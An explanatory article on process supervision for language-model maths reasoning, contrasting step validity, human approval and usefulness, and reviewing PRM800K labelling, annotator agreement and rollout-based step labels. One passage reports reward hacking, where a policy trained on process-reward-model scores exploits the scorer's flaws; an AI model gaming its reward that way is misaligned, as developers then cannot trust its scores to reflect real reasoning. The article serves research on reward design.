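# Do reasoning steps that people approve help reach the right answer?

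## What is the difference between a step that looks correct and a step that helps?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a short piece of text, from everything that came before. Given a mathematics problem, a modern model usually writes out some working before giving an answer, such as a line of algebra, a remark about the numbers or a running total. A step is one unit of that working, usually a line, a sentence or a paragraph, that a reader can judge separately. A trace is the whole sequence of steps.

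To train models to write better reasoning traces, developers need a way to tell good reasoning from bad. They can have people judge whether each step is acceptable, or they can check only the final answer. The two signals often agree, but they measure different things. A step can be true and clear without helping to solve the problem, and a step that a careful teacher would cross out can lead directly to the solution.

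### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

In reinforcement learning, a model (called the policy) attempts a problem, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) describes how text generation fits this scheme. The state is the problem plus everything the model has written so far. Each action adds the next piece of text to the end of the state. The reward is zero until the model stops writing, when it is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

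Outcome supervision trains a model only on whether its final answer is correct, so the training signal doesn't show which steps in a long trace were responsible for the result. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Process supervision tries to avoid it by training on judgments of the individual steps.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison of feedback on steps with feedback on final answers, using a collection of grade-school word problems called GSM8K. A program could mark the answers, which are all whole numbers, but annotators had to mark the steps by reading the model's solutions beside a reference solution and pointing to the first major mistake. Final answers were about equally accurate, with a model trained on answers alone getting 23.5% of the problems wrong,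 against 22.3% for one trained to imitate human-written solutions. The larger difference was in trace error, the share of correct-answer solutions that contain at least one wrong step. It was 12.4% at best for models trained directly against the final answer and 3.8% for the best process-based method. These trace error figures are rough. The 12.4% falls to 2.1% if an error counts only when both raters see it, and rises to 22.8% if one rater is enough.

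In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions to competition mathematics problems. They used the labels to train a process reward model (PRM), which scores each step so that people don't have to read every trace. They then sampled many solutions to each problem and kept the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N, where N is the number of solutions sampled. Selecting by PRM score gave a correct solution to 78% of the test problems, and it beat selecting with a reward model trained on final answers at every N they tried. They never trained the solution-writing model against these scores, so the result shows how well the PRM selects among finished solutions, but not what a model would learn to write if trained against it.

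*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training against answers that a fixed program can verify as the dominant way to refine reasoning models after their initial training. According to the survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, this approach is attractive because unit tests for code and reference answers for mathematics give a clear pass or fail without costly and noisy human judgments. But such checks need a problem with an accessible answer, and one verdict per trace is too sparse to correct particular steps. The reward also depends only on the answer, not on the reasoning before it, so *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) argues for training objectives that target the reasoning directly.

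Scoring the steps has a different weakness, because the process reward model (PRM) that scores them is itself a trained model with flaws. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy trained directly on the PRM's scores can exploit those flaws. This is called reward hacking, which means earning high reward through behaviour the designers did not want.

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, note that some researchers use the term "process reward model" for a model that predicts whether a step is correct, and others for a model that predicts whether the solution will eventually succeed. A score of 0.9 could therefore mean "this line is probably free of error" or "a solution that continues from here will probably come out right". Lambert, in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, makes the same point about the usual labels of −1,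 0 and 1, which record whether the step is correct and not necessarily whether the model is on the right path. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) also distinguishes the type of model from the data used to train it, because developers can train a step-by-step scorer using only final answers.

### Validity, approval and usefulness

Three properties of a step are easy to confuse. The first is validity. A step is valid if it has no errors, given the problem and the steps before it, regardless of who reads it. In formal logic, a program can check this. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026), which uses an automatic solver to supervise logical reasoning, counts a step as valid if it is consistent with the premises and its denial contradicts them. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends explicit mechanical checks like this over judgments of plausibility where possible. For mathematics written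 in ordinary prose, such checks are often impossible, so people judge the steps instead.

Approval is a person's judgment that a step is acceptable, or a trained model's imitation of that judgment. It is usually good evidence that the step is valid, but a labeller can approve a mistaken step or reject a valid one that looks strange. Approval also depends on the labelling instructions.

Usefulness is an effect on the result, and to define it one needs a forecast. Let s be a point in a trace, meaning the problem and all the text so far. The success probability at that point is

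V(s) = the probability that a given policy, continuing from s, reaches the correct answer.

The reinforcement-learning literature calls this the value of the state. Value is easy to confuse with reward, and Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, puts that confusion at the head of a list of practical pitfalls. Halfway through a trace the reward is still zero, while the value may be anything from 0 to 1. The usefulness of a step is the change it makes to the value:

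A = V(after the step) − V(before it).

Researchers call A the advantage. The general definition compares the expected reward after an action with the expected reward before it. That comparison reduces to this subtraction because adding text has only one possible result and there are no intermediate rewards.

V before a step is the average of V after it, taken over all the steps the model might write next and weighted by how likely each is. A step therefore has positive usefulness only if it is better than what the model would typically have written in its place. Since V ends at 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the usefulness of all the steps in a successful trace must add up to 1 minus the starting probability. If the model starts with a 60% chance of reaching the right answer, the usefulness of the steps in a successful trace adds up to 0.40, however many steps there are.

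### One sum, four possible next steps

The sum 1 + 3 + 5 + … + 99 is 2,500. Suppose a fairly weak model, given only the problem, reaches this answer in 60% of its attempts. This figure and the others in the table are made up for illustration.

| Next step | Validity | Likely approval | V before | V after | Usefulness A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "All the terms are odd numbers." | Valid | Approved | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
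| "There are 50 terms and their average is 50." | Valid | Approved | 0.60 | 0.98 | +0.38 |
| "The first totals are 1, 4 and 9, so this one should be 50²." | Unproved | Markers may disagree | 0.60 | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| "There are 49 terms." | Wrong | Rejected, if the marker recounts | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.50 |

The remark about odd numbers is correct but adds nothing, because the problem already shows the terms. In *Valid ≠ Necessary*, Lee and Yu (2026) distinguish whether a step is true from whether it is needed. They inserted five kinds of true but unnecessary steps into solutions of GSM8K problems: exact repetition, paraphrase, splitting one operation into many tiny ones, circular reasoning, and correct but irrelevant statements.

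A logic solver can catch some correct steps that don't help. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* calls a valid step novel if it is not a tautology, does not restate a premise and does not already follow from the steps accepted so far. But a novel step may still not be useful. "The first ten terms add up to 100" would be a new and correct deduction, but it would not help a model that planned to multiply 50 by 50.

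Counting the terms accounts for nearly all of the increase in the probability of success. Only 50 × 50 remains, and the missing 0.02 is the chance that the model gets it wrong. If the model opened with the remark about odd numbers, then counted, then multiplied correctly, the three steps would contribute 0.00, 0.38 and 0.02. Real traces can be just as uneven. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated how much each step changed the probability of success on a set of competition problems, and most steps made little or no difference. In a solution they give as an example, a single step was critical, and the model always finished correctly after it.

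The guess from the pattern is harder to classify. Three examples do not prove a rule. This rule does hold for every n, because n² − (n − 1)² = 2n − 1, which is the nth odd number, but the model has not shown that. "The total is 50²" is valid if a valid step is any statement that must be true given the premises, but not if the step has to follow from the lines above it. A marker could therefore accept or reject it. The step is clearly useful, since a model that writes 50² will almost always go on to write 2,500.

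The model made an ordinary counting mistake. It halved the distance from 1 to 99, which is 98, to get 49, but didn't add one for the first term. Most continuations from this step multiply 49 by 50 and end at 2,450. In the other 10%, the model recounts.

### The same step in the hands of another model

Every V in the table is for one weak model. For a model that always gets this sum right, V is 1.00 both before and after the terms are counted, so counting them has a usefulness of zero, even though the step is still valid. If that model also recovers from the miscount every time, the miscount has a usefulness of zero too. A model that cannot multiply two-digit numbers fails whichever step it starts from, so again no step makes a difference.

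*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure of progress for training. One policy writes the steps, another policy called the prover continues from them, and progress is the change in the prover's success rate. A prover that can succeed from any step doesn't separate good steps from bad ones, and a very weak prover has a similar problem. We therefore can't say whether a step is useful without specifying which policy continues from it.

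The same paper shows why we need to distinguish the change in V from V itself. In one of its examples, one step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 in a promising partial solution, while another raises it by 0.20 in a less promising one. A search that ranks partial solutions by their chance of success keeps the harmful step and discards the helpful one, because the score mostly reflects how promising each solution was before the step.

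Nobody can read V off the page, so researchers estimate it by rollouts. A rollout is a sampled continuation from a partial solution to a final answer. The basic procedure is to stop at a point in the trace, feed the text so far back to the model, sample K continuations and count how many end in the correct answer:

estimated V(s) = (number of correct answers) / K.

To estimate how much a step helps, researchers can sample continuations from just before and just after it and subtract the first success rate from the second. If 6 of 10 continuations succeed before the terms are counted and all 10 succeed afterwards, the estimate is +0.4. Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that language suits this method unusually well, because restarting from any point takes only a copy of the partial solution. Few of the environments in which researchers train other systems allow such restarts.

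Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, used rollouts to label steps without human annotators. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer and had a second model, the completer, finish each partial solution eight times. Their soft label is the share of the eight that succeed. Their hard label, which they used to train their PRM, is 1 if at least one succeeds and 0 otherwise. Both labels depend on V after the step, not on V before it, so a step that doesn't help can still score well. In the odd-number sum, the remark that all the terms are odd contributes nothing, but it would get a hard label of 1 about 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.4⁸). Even the miscount would get a 1 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸). Any estimate from a handful of samples is also noisy, and *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) adds that the estimate holds only for the way the continuations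 were sampled.

### Groundedness, validity, coherence and utility

Researchers have proposed many other standards for judging steps, often under inconsistent names. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, sort them into four criteria. A step is grounded if it is true to the information in the question, so a trace that miscopies the sum as ending in 97 is not grounded. A step is valid if it contains no error, so the miscount is invalid. A step is coherent if earlier steps have supplied what it relies on. "Now multiply by 50" is incoherent if no earlier step explains where the 50 comes from, even if a reader could work it out and find the instruction correct. A step has utility if it contributes to reaching the correct final answer.

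Approval is not one of these four criteria. It is a verdict that a marker may base on any mixture of them. Coherence leaves the most room for personal taste. Lee and Hockenmaier mention a science fact, "A part of something is present in that something", that annotators of one dataset marked as necessary to an explanation and annotators of another marked as unnecessary.

Utility is the closest to usefulness, but the survey gives two definitions of it. Under the first, a step has utility if it belongs to a known correct solution. In the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers to make 24, the move 5 + 7 = 12 counts because 12 − 6 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24 complete a solution. Under the second, utility is based on the probability of reaching the correct answer from that step onwards, which is V after the step. The pattern guess would fail the first test if the reference solution counted terms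 and took averages, but it would score 0.95 on the second. The remark about odd numbers would score 0.60 on the second, even though the model had that chance of success before writing it. Usefulness is the difference A, so it excludes the chance that already existed.

Validity and utility are independent by definition because judging them takes different information. Checking validity requires the problem, the step and the lines above it, but not the answer key or the model's later behaviour. To estimate utility by rollouts, one needs a policy and an answer key, and nobody has to read the step. In practice the two will often go together, since an error tends to carry through to the answer, as the miscount does. Lee and Hockenmaier give their criteria different aims but allow that one step can fail several at once.

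The survey's evidence that a step's correctness differs from its helpfulness comes mostly from solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. It describes shortcut reasoning, in which a model writes an invalid argument but guesses the answer directly from the question. It also cites ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which people have marked the first error. Among solutions with correct answers, the share with faulty reasoning reached 51.8% on olympiad-level problems. This is strong evidence that a correct answer does not guarantee valid steps, but much weaker evidence that invalid steps help. A model may reach the answer because of a faulty step, in spite of it, or without using it. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing the probability of success before and after the step.

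## What are people asked to judge when they label a step?

People who label steps follow written instructions, so a label depends on the instructions as well as the step. The two teams whose approach to step labelling others followed asked labellers to consider both whether a step was valid and whether it was likely to make progress. Uesato and colleagues collected labels for grade-school word problems in 2022, and Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, a dataset of labels for competition mathematics, in 2023.

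### Definitions of a good step

Uesato and colleagues told their annotators to mark a step as a major mistake if its information was incorrect, or if the model could no longer reach the correct solution without undoing the step. Annotators can apply the second test only by imagining how the solution might continue. A true statement could fail that test by committing the solution to a method that cannot work, but a true statement that adds nothing passes both tests because there is nothing to undo.

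Lightman and colleagues asked people to label each step positive, neutral or negative. In the appendix, they define a neutral step as one that is appropriate in context, reasonable, correct and limited to computations that are easy to verify. A positive step has all these qualities and also makes progress towards the solution. Every other step is negative.

The main text of the same paper instead defines a positive step as correct and reasonable, a negative step as incorrect or unreasonable, and a neutral step as ambiguous. Its examples of neutral steps are a "subtly misleading" step and a poor suggestion that is still technically valid. A neutral label could therefore mean that the marker had doubts about the step, or thought it was fine but made no progress toward the solution.

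The table applies the 2022 rule and the PRM800K appendix to the four possible next steps in computing the sum 1 + 3 + 5 + … + 99. Its usefulness figures are the invented ones used earlier.

| Next step | 2022 rule | PRM800K appendix | Usefulness A |
|---|---|---|---|
| "All the terms are odd numbers." | Correct | Neutral | 0.00 |
| "There are 50 terms and their average is 50." | Correct | Positive | +0.38 |
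| "The first totals are 1, 4 and 9, so this one should be 50²." | Probably correct | Depends on the marker | +0.35 |
| "There are 49 terms." | Major mistake | Negative | −0.50 |

The instructions for the second, much larger phase of PRM800K are closer to the appendix. Labellers chose between Great, Okay and Bad. A Great step had to be correct, quick to verify, appropriate and insightful. "Quick" meant about 30 seconds, and a step that needed pencil and paper to check was Bad even if it was right. "Insightful" meant a reasonable thing for a smart person to try, even if the direction later turned out to be wrong, as long as this wasn't obvious at the time. Labellers therefore gave positive labels to steps that looked to them like progress, with no check on whether the model went on to succeed.

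One example on the sheet was finding the last digit of 2 to the power 10,000. A solver might start by listing the last digits of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Labellers were supposed to rate the first few lines Great because they reveal a pattern, then switch to Okay somewhere between the sixth and the tenth power because the solver is stalling. They could choose the exact point. Writing out the definition of n! could also be Great or Okay, depending on whether the labeller saw it as a first step or as a restatement of the obvious. Labellers were told not to worry about being fully systematic in such cases.

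A labelled solution published with the PRM800K data shows how strict this judgment could be. The problem asks for the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The model first restated the goal, and the labeller marked that neutral. The model then proposed to factor both numbers into primes and look for the common ones. The labeller marked this neutral too, although the reference solution uses the same method. The next step factored 200,000 incorrectly and got a negative label. The labeller could not tell whether the proposal had raised the model's chance of success or whether the model would have factored the numbers anyway.

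### Counting neutral steps as positive

PRM800K keeps the neutral label separate, which lets its users decide later what to do with it. The PRM that Lightman and colleagues trained on the data predicts three probabilities for each step: p₊ for a positive label, p₀ for neutral and p₋ for negative. To score a whole solution, they multiplied the step scores together. There are two ways to define the step score:

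neutral counted as positive: p₊ + p₀, which equals 1 − p₋

neutral counted as negative: p₊ alone.

Suppose the PRM gives the remark about odd numbers a probability of 0.10 for positive, 0.85 for neutral and 0.05 for negative, and gives the step that counts the terms 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. With neutral counted as positive, both steps score 0.95. With neutral counted as negative, the remark scores 0.10 and the counting step 0.90. Counting neutral as positive loses the only part of the label that recorded progress, so the score is just the probability that a marker would find nothing to object to.

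Lightman and colleagues used the first method for their main results, and the choice changed the share of problems solved by less than one percentage point. But they were choosing among finished solutions, where a few steps that made no progress did little harm because every candidate already had an answer. A model still writing its solution could get as much credit for a remark that adds nothing as for the decisive step. In the first phase of labelling, some solutions did stall on neutral steps.

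Lee and Hockenmaier divide the training data for process reward models into validity data, such as correctness labels, and utility data, which records estimates of the probability of success. PRM800K is close to validity data when its users merge the neutral label with the positive one, although it also penalises steps that are hard to check. If users keep the two labels separate, the dataset also records people's opinions about whether a step makes progress. Those opinions are not estimates of the probability of success, because no one sampled continuations to see where the steps led.

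### What the labellers could see

Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators a reference solution, which makes errors easier to spot but can also lead annotators to favor that solution's approach. The researchers initially asked annotators to write a corrected version of each mistaken step, and some corrections stayed too close to the reference solution even when the model had been following a different, valid approach. The team dropped the request, partly for this reason and partly because it could not specify the task precisely enough.

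Lightman and colleagues withheld reference solutions to avoid biasing labellers towards one solution path. They gave labellers the correct final answer because it sometimes helped them clear up misunderstandings, but knowing the answer could introduce another bias, called outcome bias. In experiments published in 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people rated the thinking behind medical decisions and gambles more highly when the result was good, although the decision-maker could not have known the result.

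The parallel with mathematics is only partial, because a good gamble can lose, whereas a wrong answer to a sum means there is an error somewhere in a complete solution. A labeller who knows the answer is wrong is therefore right to look harder for an error. But knowing the answer may also lead the labeller to blame a harmless but odd-looking step, or to let a doubtful step pass because the answer was right. Neither team reported comparing labellers who knew the answer with labellers who didn't, so the size of this effect on step labels is unknown.

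There is some direct evidence that information from outside an argument affects how experts judge it. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians evaluated arguments that supposedly came from either fellow mathematicians or undergraduates, and they judged identical arguments differently depending on the supposed author. The study is too small to show how common the effect is, and an author's identity is a different kind of clue from a correct answer.

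### Stopping at the first error

Labellers in the main phase of PRM800K stopped at the first negative step. Lightman and colleagues chose this rule to keep the comparison with outcome supervision simple, because the step labels for a wrong solution then added only the location of its first mistake. They also wanted to limit the labellers' work. Without an answer key, a person already has to look for the first mistake to decide whether a solution is correct, so recording its location takes little extra effort.

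Uesato and colleagues also asked people to mark only the first major mistake. They then automatically labeled every step before it "correct", and the mistake and every step after it "incorrect". Each label therefore records whether the solution so far contains a major mistake, not whether the step itself is sound. If a model miscounts the terms of the odd-number sum, notices, recounts and gets 2,500, the recount is still labeled "incorrect".

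Neither scheme records how much an error lowers the chance of success. In the invented example, the miscount cuts that chance from 0.60 to 0.10. A slip that the model nearly always repairs might cut it from 0.60 to 0.59. Both errors would get the same label, and the labels after that point would be missing or all negative, so they would not show the repair.

### The choice of solutions and labellers

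Most of the solutions in PRM800K are wrong, by design. In the second phase, Lightman and colleagues picked solutions that their best PRM rated highly but that reached a wrong answer, which they called "convincing wrong-answer" solutions. The PRM must have misrated at least one step in each, so human labels for them were likely to be useful training data. They did this over ten rounds, retraining the PRM between rounds.

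As a result, only 13.2% of second-phase solutions ended in a correct answer, compared with 85.1% in the small first phase. But 74.1% of the second-phase step labels marked the step as correct, because wrong solutions often begin with correct steps. Selecting solutions this way is good for finding errors that fool a PRM, but the resulting sample is poor for studying how approval relates to success, because it has few successful solutions in which a person might have rejected a step that helped. The selection may also have taught labellers to expect a mistake in every solution. Uesato and colleagues similarly collected training labels only on problems where the model's most common answer was wrong.

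Both teams also selected the labellers. Lightman and colleagues had each candidate for the second phase label 30 test questions, and admitted those who agreed with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. They mixed 10 to 20 more test problems into each round and removed people whose quality fell too far. The researchers had marked which steps in these problems could reasonably be called incorrect, and they checked whether labellers consistently marked those steps as incorrect. They did not check whether labellers agreed on the distinction between neutral and positive, which depends on progress. The paper gives no figure for agreement between labellers, either on that distinction or overall.

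Uesato and colleagues tested 91 candidate annotators on four solutions for which three of the researchers agreed about the first major mistake, and admitted the 21 who got at least three right. They then had two people label 20% of the training problems and dropped every annotator whose agreement with the others was below 75%. This removed four people and 21% of the data, leaving 1,560 solutions to 530 problems.

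The researchers checked the disagreements and found that the people they dropped had usually made errors, which supports dropping them. But a qualifying test made of clear-cut mistakes is weak evidence of how someone will judge a doubtful step. Filtering by agreement also removes people with unusual standards, along with careless ones.

### How often two markers disagree

After this filtering, annotators agreed 92% of the time on the first wrong step in the training data. Agreement was lower on the solutions that the team used for its trace error figures, all of which had correct final answers. Two markers gave the same verdict on whether the whole trace was sound 87% of the time, which sounds similar but is much weaker. Most of these traces were sound, so two people who approved nearly everything without reading it would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

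κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.915 for finding the first wrong step and 0.34 for judging the traces with correct answers. A kappa of 0.34 with 87% observed agreement implies that chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement. Uesato and colleagues explain the gap between the two kappas by noting that a solution with a wrong answer often contains one clear mistake, while a flaw in a solution with a right answer can be more subtle.

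The trace error ranges also show that markers disagreed. For a model trained on final answers and sampled by majority vote, trace error was 7.9% if both markers had to see an error and 31.7% if one was enough, so they disagreed on 23.8% of the traces. For the model with the lowest average trace error, 3.4%, the range was 0.0% to 6.8%, which means the two markers never rejected the same trace. This much disagreement probably doesn't change the ranking of very different methods, but a difference of one or two points between good models does not mean much.

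Some disagreements come from presentation. One solution to a problem about face masks says "there are 2 days in a day", then does the calculation the problem needs, 6 times 2, and gets the right answer, 12. The researchers count the trace as wrong because the quoted statement is false as English. An annotator rejected another solution because of a blank line before the answer, but the researchers would have accepted it. That solution was one of only five traces they drew at random to illustrate trace errors.

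### Can experts agree on what is valid?

Having better mathematicians label the steps would probably help only partly. Studies of how mathematicians check proofs suggest that expertise helps a great deal with finding definite errors but much less with judging gaps, where the reader has to decide how much explanation is enough.

In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock had 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates judge six short arguments. Three contained clear mistakes, and all 12 mathematicians rejected all three. The students accepted them in 28 of 54 judgments, no better than chance. On the other three, the mathematicians split 7 to 5, 5 to 7 and 6 to 6. Some objected to style or order, and others wanted to know which definitions the writer was assuming.

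Inglis and Alcock could not tell whether the splits came from oversights or from different standards. If they came from oversights, mathematicians who had missed a problem should change their verdict when told about it. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) tested this with 109 research mathematicians and one argument from undergraduate calculus in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*. The mathematicians again disagreed, and those who had accepted the argument usually kept to their verdict after reading another mathematician's reason for rejecting it. Applied mathematicians were also more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. Both results suggest that the mathematicians were applying different standards.

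Experts can agree about standard arguments and still disagree about unfamiliar ones. In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians whether five arguments qualified as proofs. The mathematicians largely agreed about typical proofs that used standard methods of inference, but disagreed about a visual argument and one that relied on a computer. They regarded both as atypical and knew that colleagues might judge them differently.

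The closest parallel to step labelling is Weber (2008), *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, which recorded eight mathematicians thinking aloud as they checked number theory arguments line by line. Of the 225 assertions they could have questioned, they accepted 122 at once without comment, rejected 20 and could not decide on 6. They were unsure about the other 77 at first, then satisfied themselves that the assertions were true. They used a full logical argument for only 15 of these, reasoned informally from the properties of the numbers involved for 33, and relied on examples for 19, including two where a single example was enough.

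Experts often approve a step because it seems plausible, without checking it completely. This is quick and usually right, since experts recognise familiar moves, but their approval is less reliable when an unsound step looks familiar.

The argument that most divided Weber's mathematicians went straight from "n × n is a multiple of 3" to "n is a multiple of 3" without justifying the step. The step is valid because 3 is prime, and all eight knew the theorem that justifies it, but they did not know whether a student could assume it. Five eventually rejected the argument, though with reservations. A labeller faces the same question whenever a model skips a line. Even if the step is true and leads directly to the answer, the verdict depends on how much the labeller expects a solution to spell out.

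### Labelling practice in 2025 and 2026

People now label a smaller part of the data. *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards* (2025) lists three common sources of step labels: human annotators, rollouts, and a language model acting as judge. The project used rollouts and a model judge because human labels cost too much. The judge, GPT-4o, rated steps as good, neutral or bad. A good step had to be logical, relevant and correct, but it did not have to make progress. The meaning of "neutral" changed again, this time to a relevant step with minor flaws or gaps. The same three labels would therefore mean different things for a PRM trained on these ratings and one trained on PRM800K.

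Where people do label steps, the older design is still in use. *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*, part of the documentation for the annotation program Potato, describes a step-labelling screen based on PRM800K. By default, the annotator clicks on the first incorrect step and the program marks every earlier step as correct. The neutral label is optional. Screening tests also remain common. For *OMIBench* (2026), a set of olympiad problems that involve several images, graduate-level annotators checked and refined explanations written by language models. They first had to match expert judgments on at least 80% of a 30-item test. They saw the final answer and, where one existed, the reference solution, so the earlier concern about favouring one route applies here too.

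*GRACE* (2026) is a benchmark of reasoning about supplied texts. Language models labelled the training set by consensus, and people labelled the test set. The test traces were harder than average because they were ones on which the model judges had disagreed. Pairs of trained annotators judged whether each step was faithful to the source text, with a kappa of 0.82, and identified the type of error, with a kappa of 0.75. A fifth person settled the remaining disputes. This is strong agreement on difficult material, but checking a step against a supplied text is a narrower task than judging a move in an unfinished proof.

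A language model can sometimes judge a well-specified question in place of a person. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), two of the researchers and a language model separately checked 664 rubric items, each a specific requirement for a response. The researchers and the model agreed on 89.3% of the items, with a kappa of 0.76. When both linked an item to a step, they chose the same step 80.7% of the time.

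Agreement drops when the question leaves more to interpretation. In *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025), three of the researchers labelled 100 steps as biased or unbiased to check the labels GPT-4o-mini gave under the same instructions. Their average kappa was 0.61 with one another but only 0.23 with the model. One researcher agreed with the model on 74% of steps, yet the kappa for that pair was 0.07, barely better than chance. A model can therefore have a high raw agreement rate without following the human standard.

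Only *MR-Align* (2025) asked annotators what a step was for. Two doctoral students assigned each step one or two of 15 reasoning strategies. They chose exactly the same labels 51% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. Agreement rises to 83% if it includes cases where one student's labels contained the other's, so many of the mismatches were partial. Exact matches are also harder with 15 categories and an optional second label than on a yes-or-no question. Even so, the two trained annotators often disagreed about a step's purpose, and neither had to predict whether the step would help the model reach the answer.

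## How closely do approval and usefulness agree when both are measured?

Measurements of approval and usefulness both have errors. Human labels of approval vary with the instructions and the person labeling. Sampling more continuations reduces the random variation in rollout estimates of usefulness, but not their dependence on the model that writes the continuations.

### How noisy are eight rollouts?

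Suppose the true success probability at some point in a trace is V and researchers sample K continuations. The typical error of their estimate is its standard error:

standard error = √(V(1 − V) / K).

With V = 0.5 and K = 8, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.18. In roughly one case in seven, two or fewer of the eight continuations will succeed, so the estimate will be 0.25 or lower.

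Usefulness is harder to measure than V because it is the difference between two estimates, each with its own error. If V is near 0.5 both before and after a step, eight rollouts on each side give the difference a standard error of 0.25. That is usually enough to identify the step that counts the terms in the odd-number sum, which raises V by 0.38, but not a step that raises it by 0.05. Reducing the standard error to 0.025, half of that smaller gain, would take about 800 rollouts on each side. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps change V very little, so eight rollouts are too few to rank ordinary steps, though they are enough to find the occasional decisive one.

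Many training sets use the hard label, which is positive if any rollout succeeds, so more rollouts make it more lenient.

| True V after the step | Chance of a positive label, 8 rollouts | Chance of a positive label, 32 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 34% | 81% |
| 0.10 | 57% | 97% |
| 0.20 | 83% | more than 99% |
| 0.50 | more than 99% | more than 99% |

A step that leaves the model with a one-in-five chance of reaching the answer therefore counts as good 83% of the time. Even so, the lenient rule seems to work best for training. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried requiring more successes before calling a step good, up to seven of the eight. The stricter the rule, the worse the PRM was at both choosing solutions and locating errors, probably because a strict rule rejects valid steps in hard problems,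 where most continuations go wrong whatever the step. The label that trains the best PRM thus records whether the model can still reach the answer, but little about how likely it is to do so.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, keep that information and deal with the sampling noise directly. Their PRM learns from the count of successes, such as 12 out of 16, and does not treat 0.75 as the exact answer. For each step it produces two numbers: μ, its estimate of V, and κ, which is larger when the estimate is more reliable. The uncertainty of the estimate is

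σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1)).

With μ = 0.75, a κ of 3 gives an uncertainty of 0.22 and a κ of 99 gives 0.04. When choosing among 16 solutions to problems that involve images, the method penalises those with many uncertain steps. It beat a standard PRM by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points on average, depending on the underlying model. Its ability to detect wrong steps stayed about the same, which makes sense because it still estimates V rather than validity.

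### Strong models rescue bad steps and weak models fail good ones

The label a step gets depends partly on which model continues from it. A weak model may fail after a good step because the rest of the problem is too hard for it. If a step contains a mistake, a strong model may correct it and reach the right answer, so the mistaken step gets a good label.

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, measured both effects on the 3,400 solutions in *ProcessBench* (2024), the benchmark in which people marked the first error. They had four open models continue each solution eight times from every step, and took the first step from which no continuation succeeded as the error. Each model also attempted each question 16 times from the start. Estimates that were too early were mostly on questions the model rarely solved. For a strong Qwen model, estimates that were too late were mostly on questions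 it usually solved, while for a weaker Llama model they were spread more evenly. Many estimates missed the human mark by only a step or two.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of scores from a PRM trained on rollout labels. The PRM gave 40 out of 100 to a step that correctly converted the base-3 number 212 to 23, and 89 to the claim that 481 is prime, although 481 is 13 × 37. The researchers attribute the low score to later failures by the model that continued the solution, and the high score to later corrections.

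The same team ran the most direct test of agreement on single steps, comparing hard labels from rollouts with the human labels on part of PRM800K. They repeated the comparison with seven different models writing the continuations. The labels matched the human ones 65% to 67% of the time for the four models that specialised in mathematics, and 61% to 63% for the three general ones. Size made little difference, as a mathematical model with 1.5 billion parameters matched the human labels as often as one with 7 billion. This would be expected if a stronger model fails less often after a good step but also recovers more often after a bad one.

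Agreement of 61% to 67% is low. Across PRM800K, 73% of the labels mark the step as correct, so on a sample with that balance, approving every step would agree with people's labels more often than any of the seven models did.

Xie and colleagues call these mismatches label noise because the correctness of a step should not depend on which model continues from it. That dependence is an error only if the label is supposed to record validity, and a mismatched label can still be an accurate measure of V. If a model nearly always goes back and factors 481, the false claim does little harm to its chances, so a high estimate of V after the claim is correct. Sampling noise, however, is an error whatever the label is for.

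This distinction matters for the corrections that researchers have proposed. Ding and colleagues divide the estimated V after a step by the model's success rate on the whole question, and cap the result at 1:

corrected label = min(V after the step / V at the start, 1).

They apply this correction to steps close to the first point where every continuation fails, and use hard labels elsewhere. They collect labels only on questions that the model usually gets right. In the odd-number example, the model starts with V = 0.60. The miscount would get 0.10 / 0.60, or 0.17. The step that counts the terms would get 1, and so would the remark that all the terms are odd, because it leaves V at 0.60. The correction makes the labels fairer to weak models, but it gives the same label to a step that helps and one that only does no harm.

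Xie and colleagues use a language model to check each successful continuation, and count it as a failure for the step being judged if it reached the answer by explicitly revising that step. This raised agreement with the human labels for all seven models used to write continuations, though never above 71%. In a second stage, the process reward model replaces labels that differ sharply from its own predictions and trains again, over several rounds.

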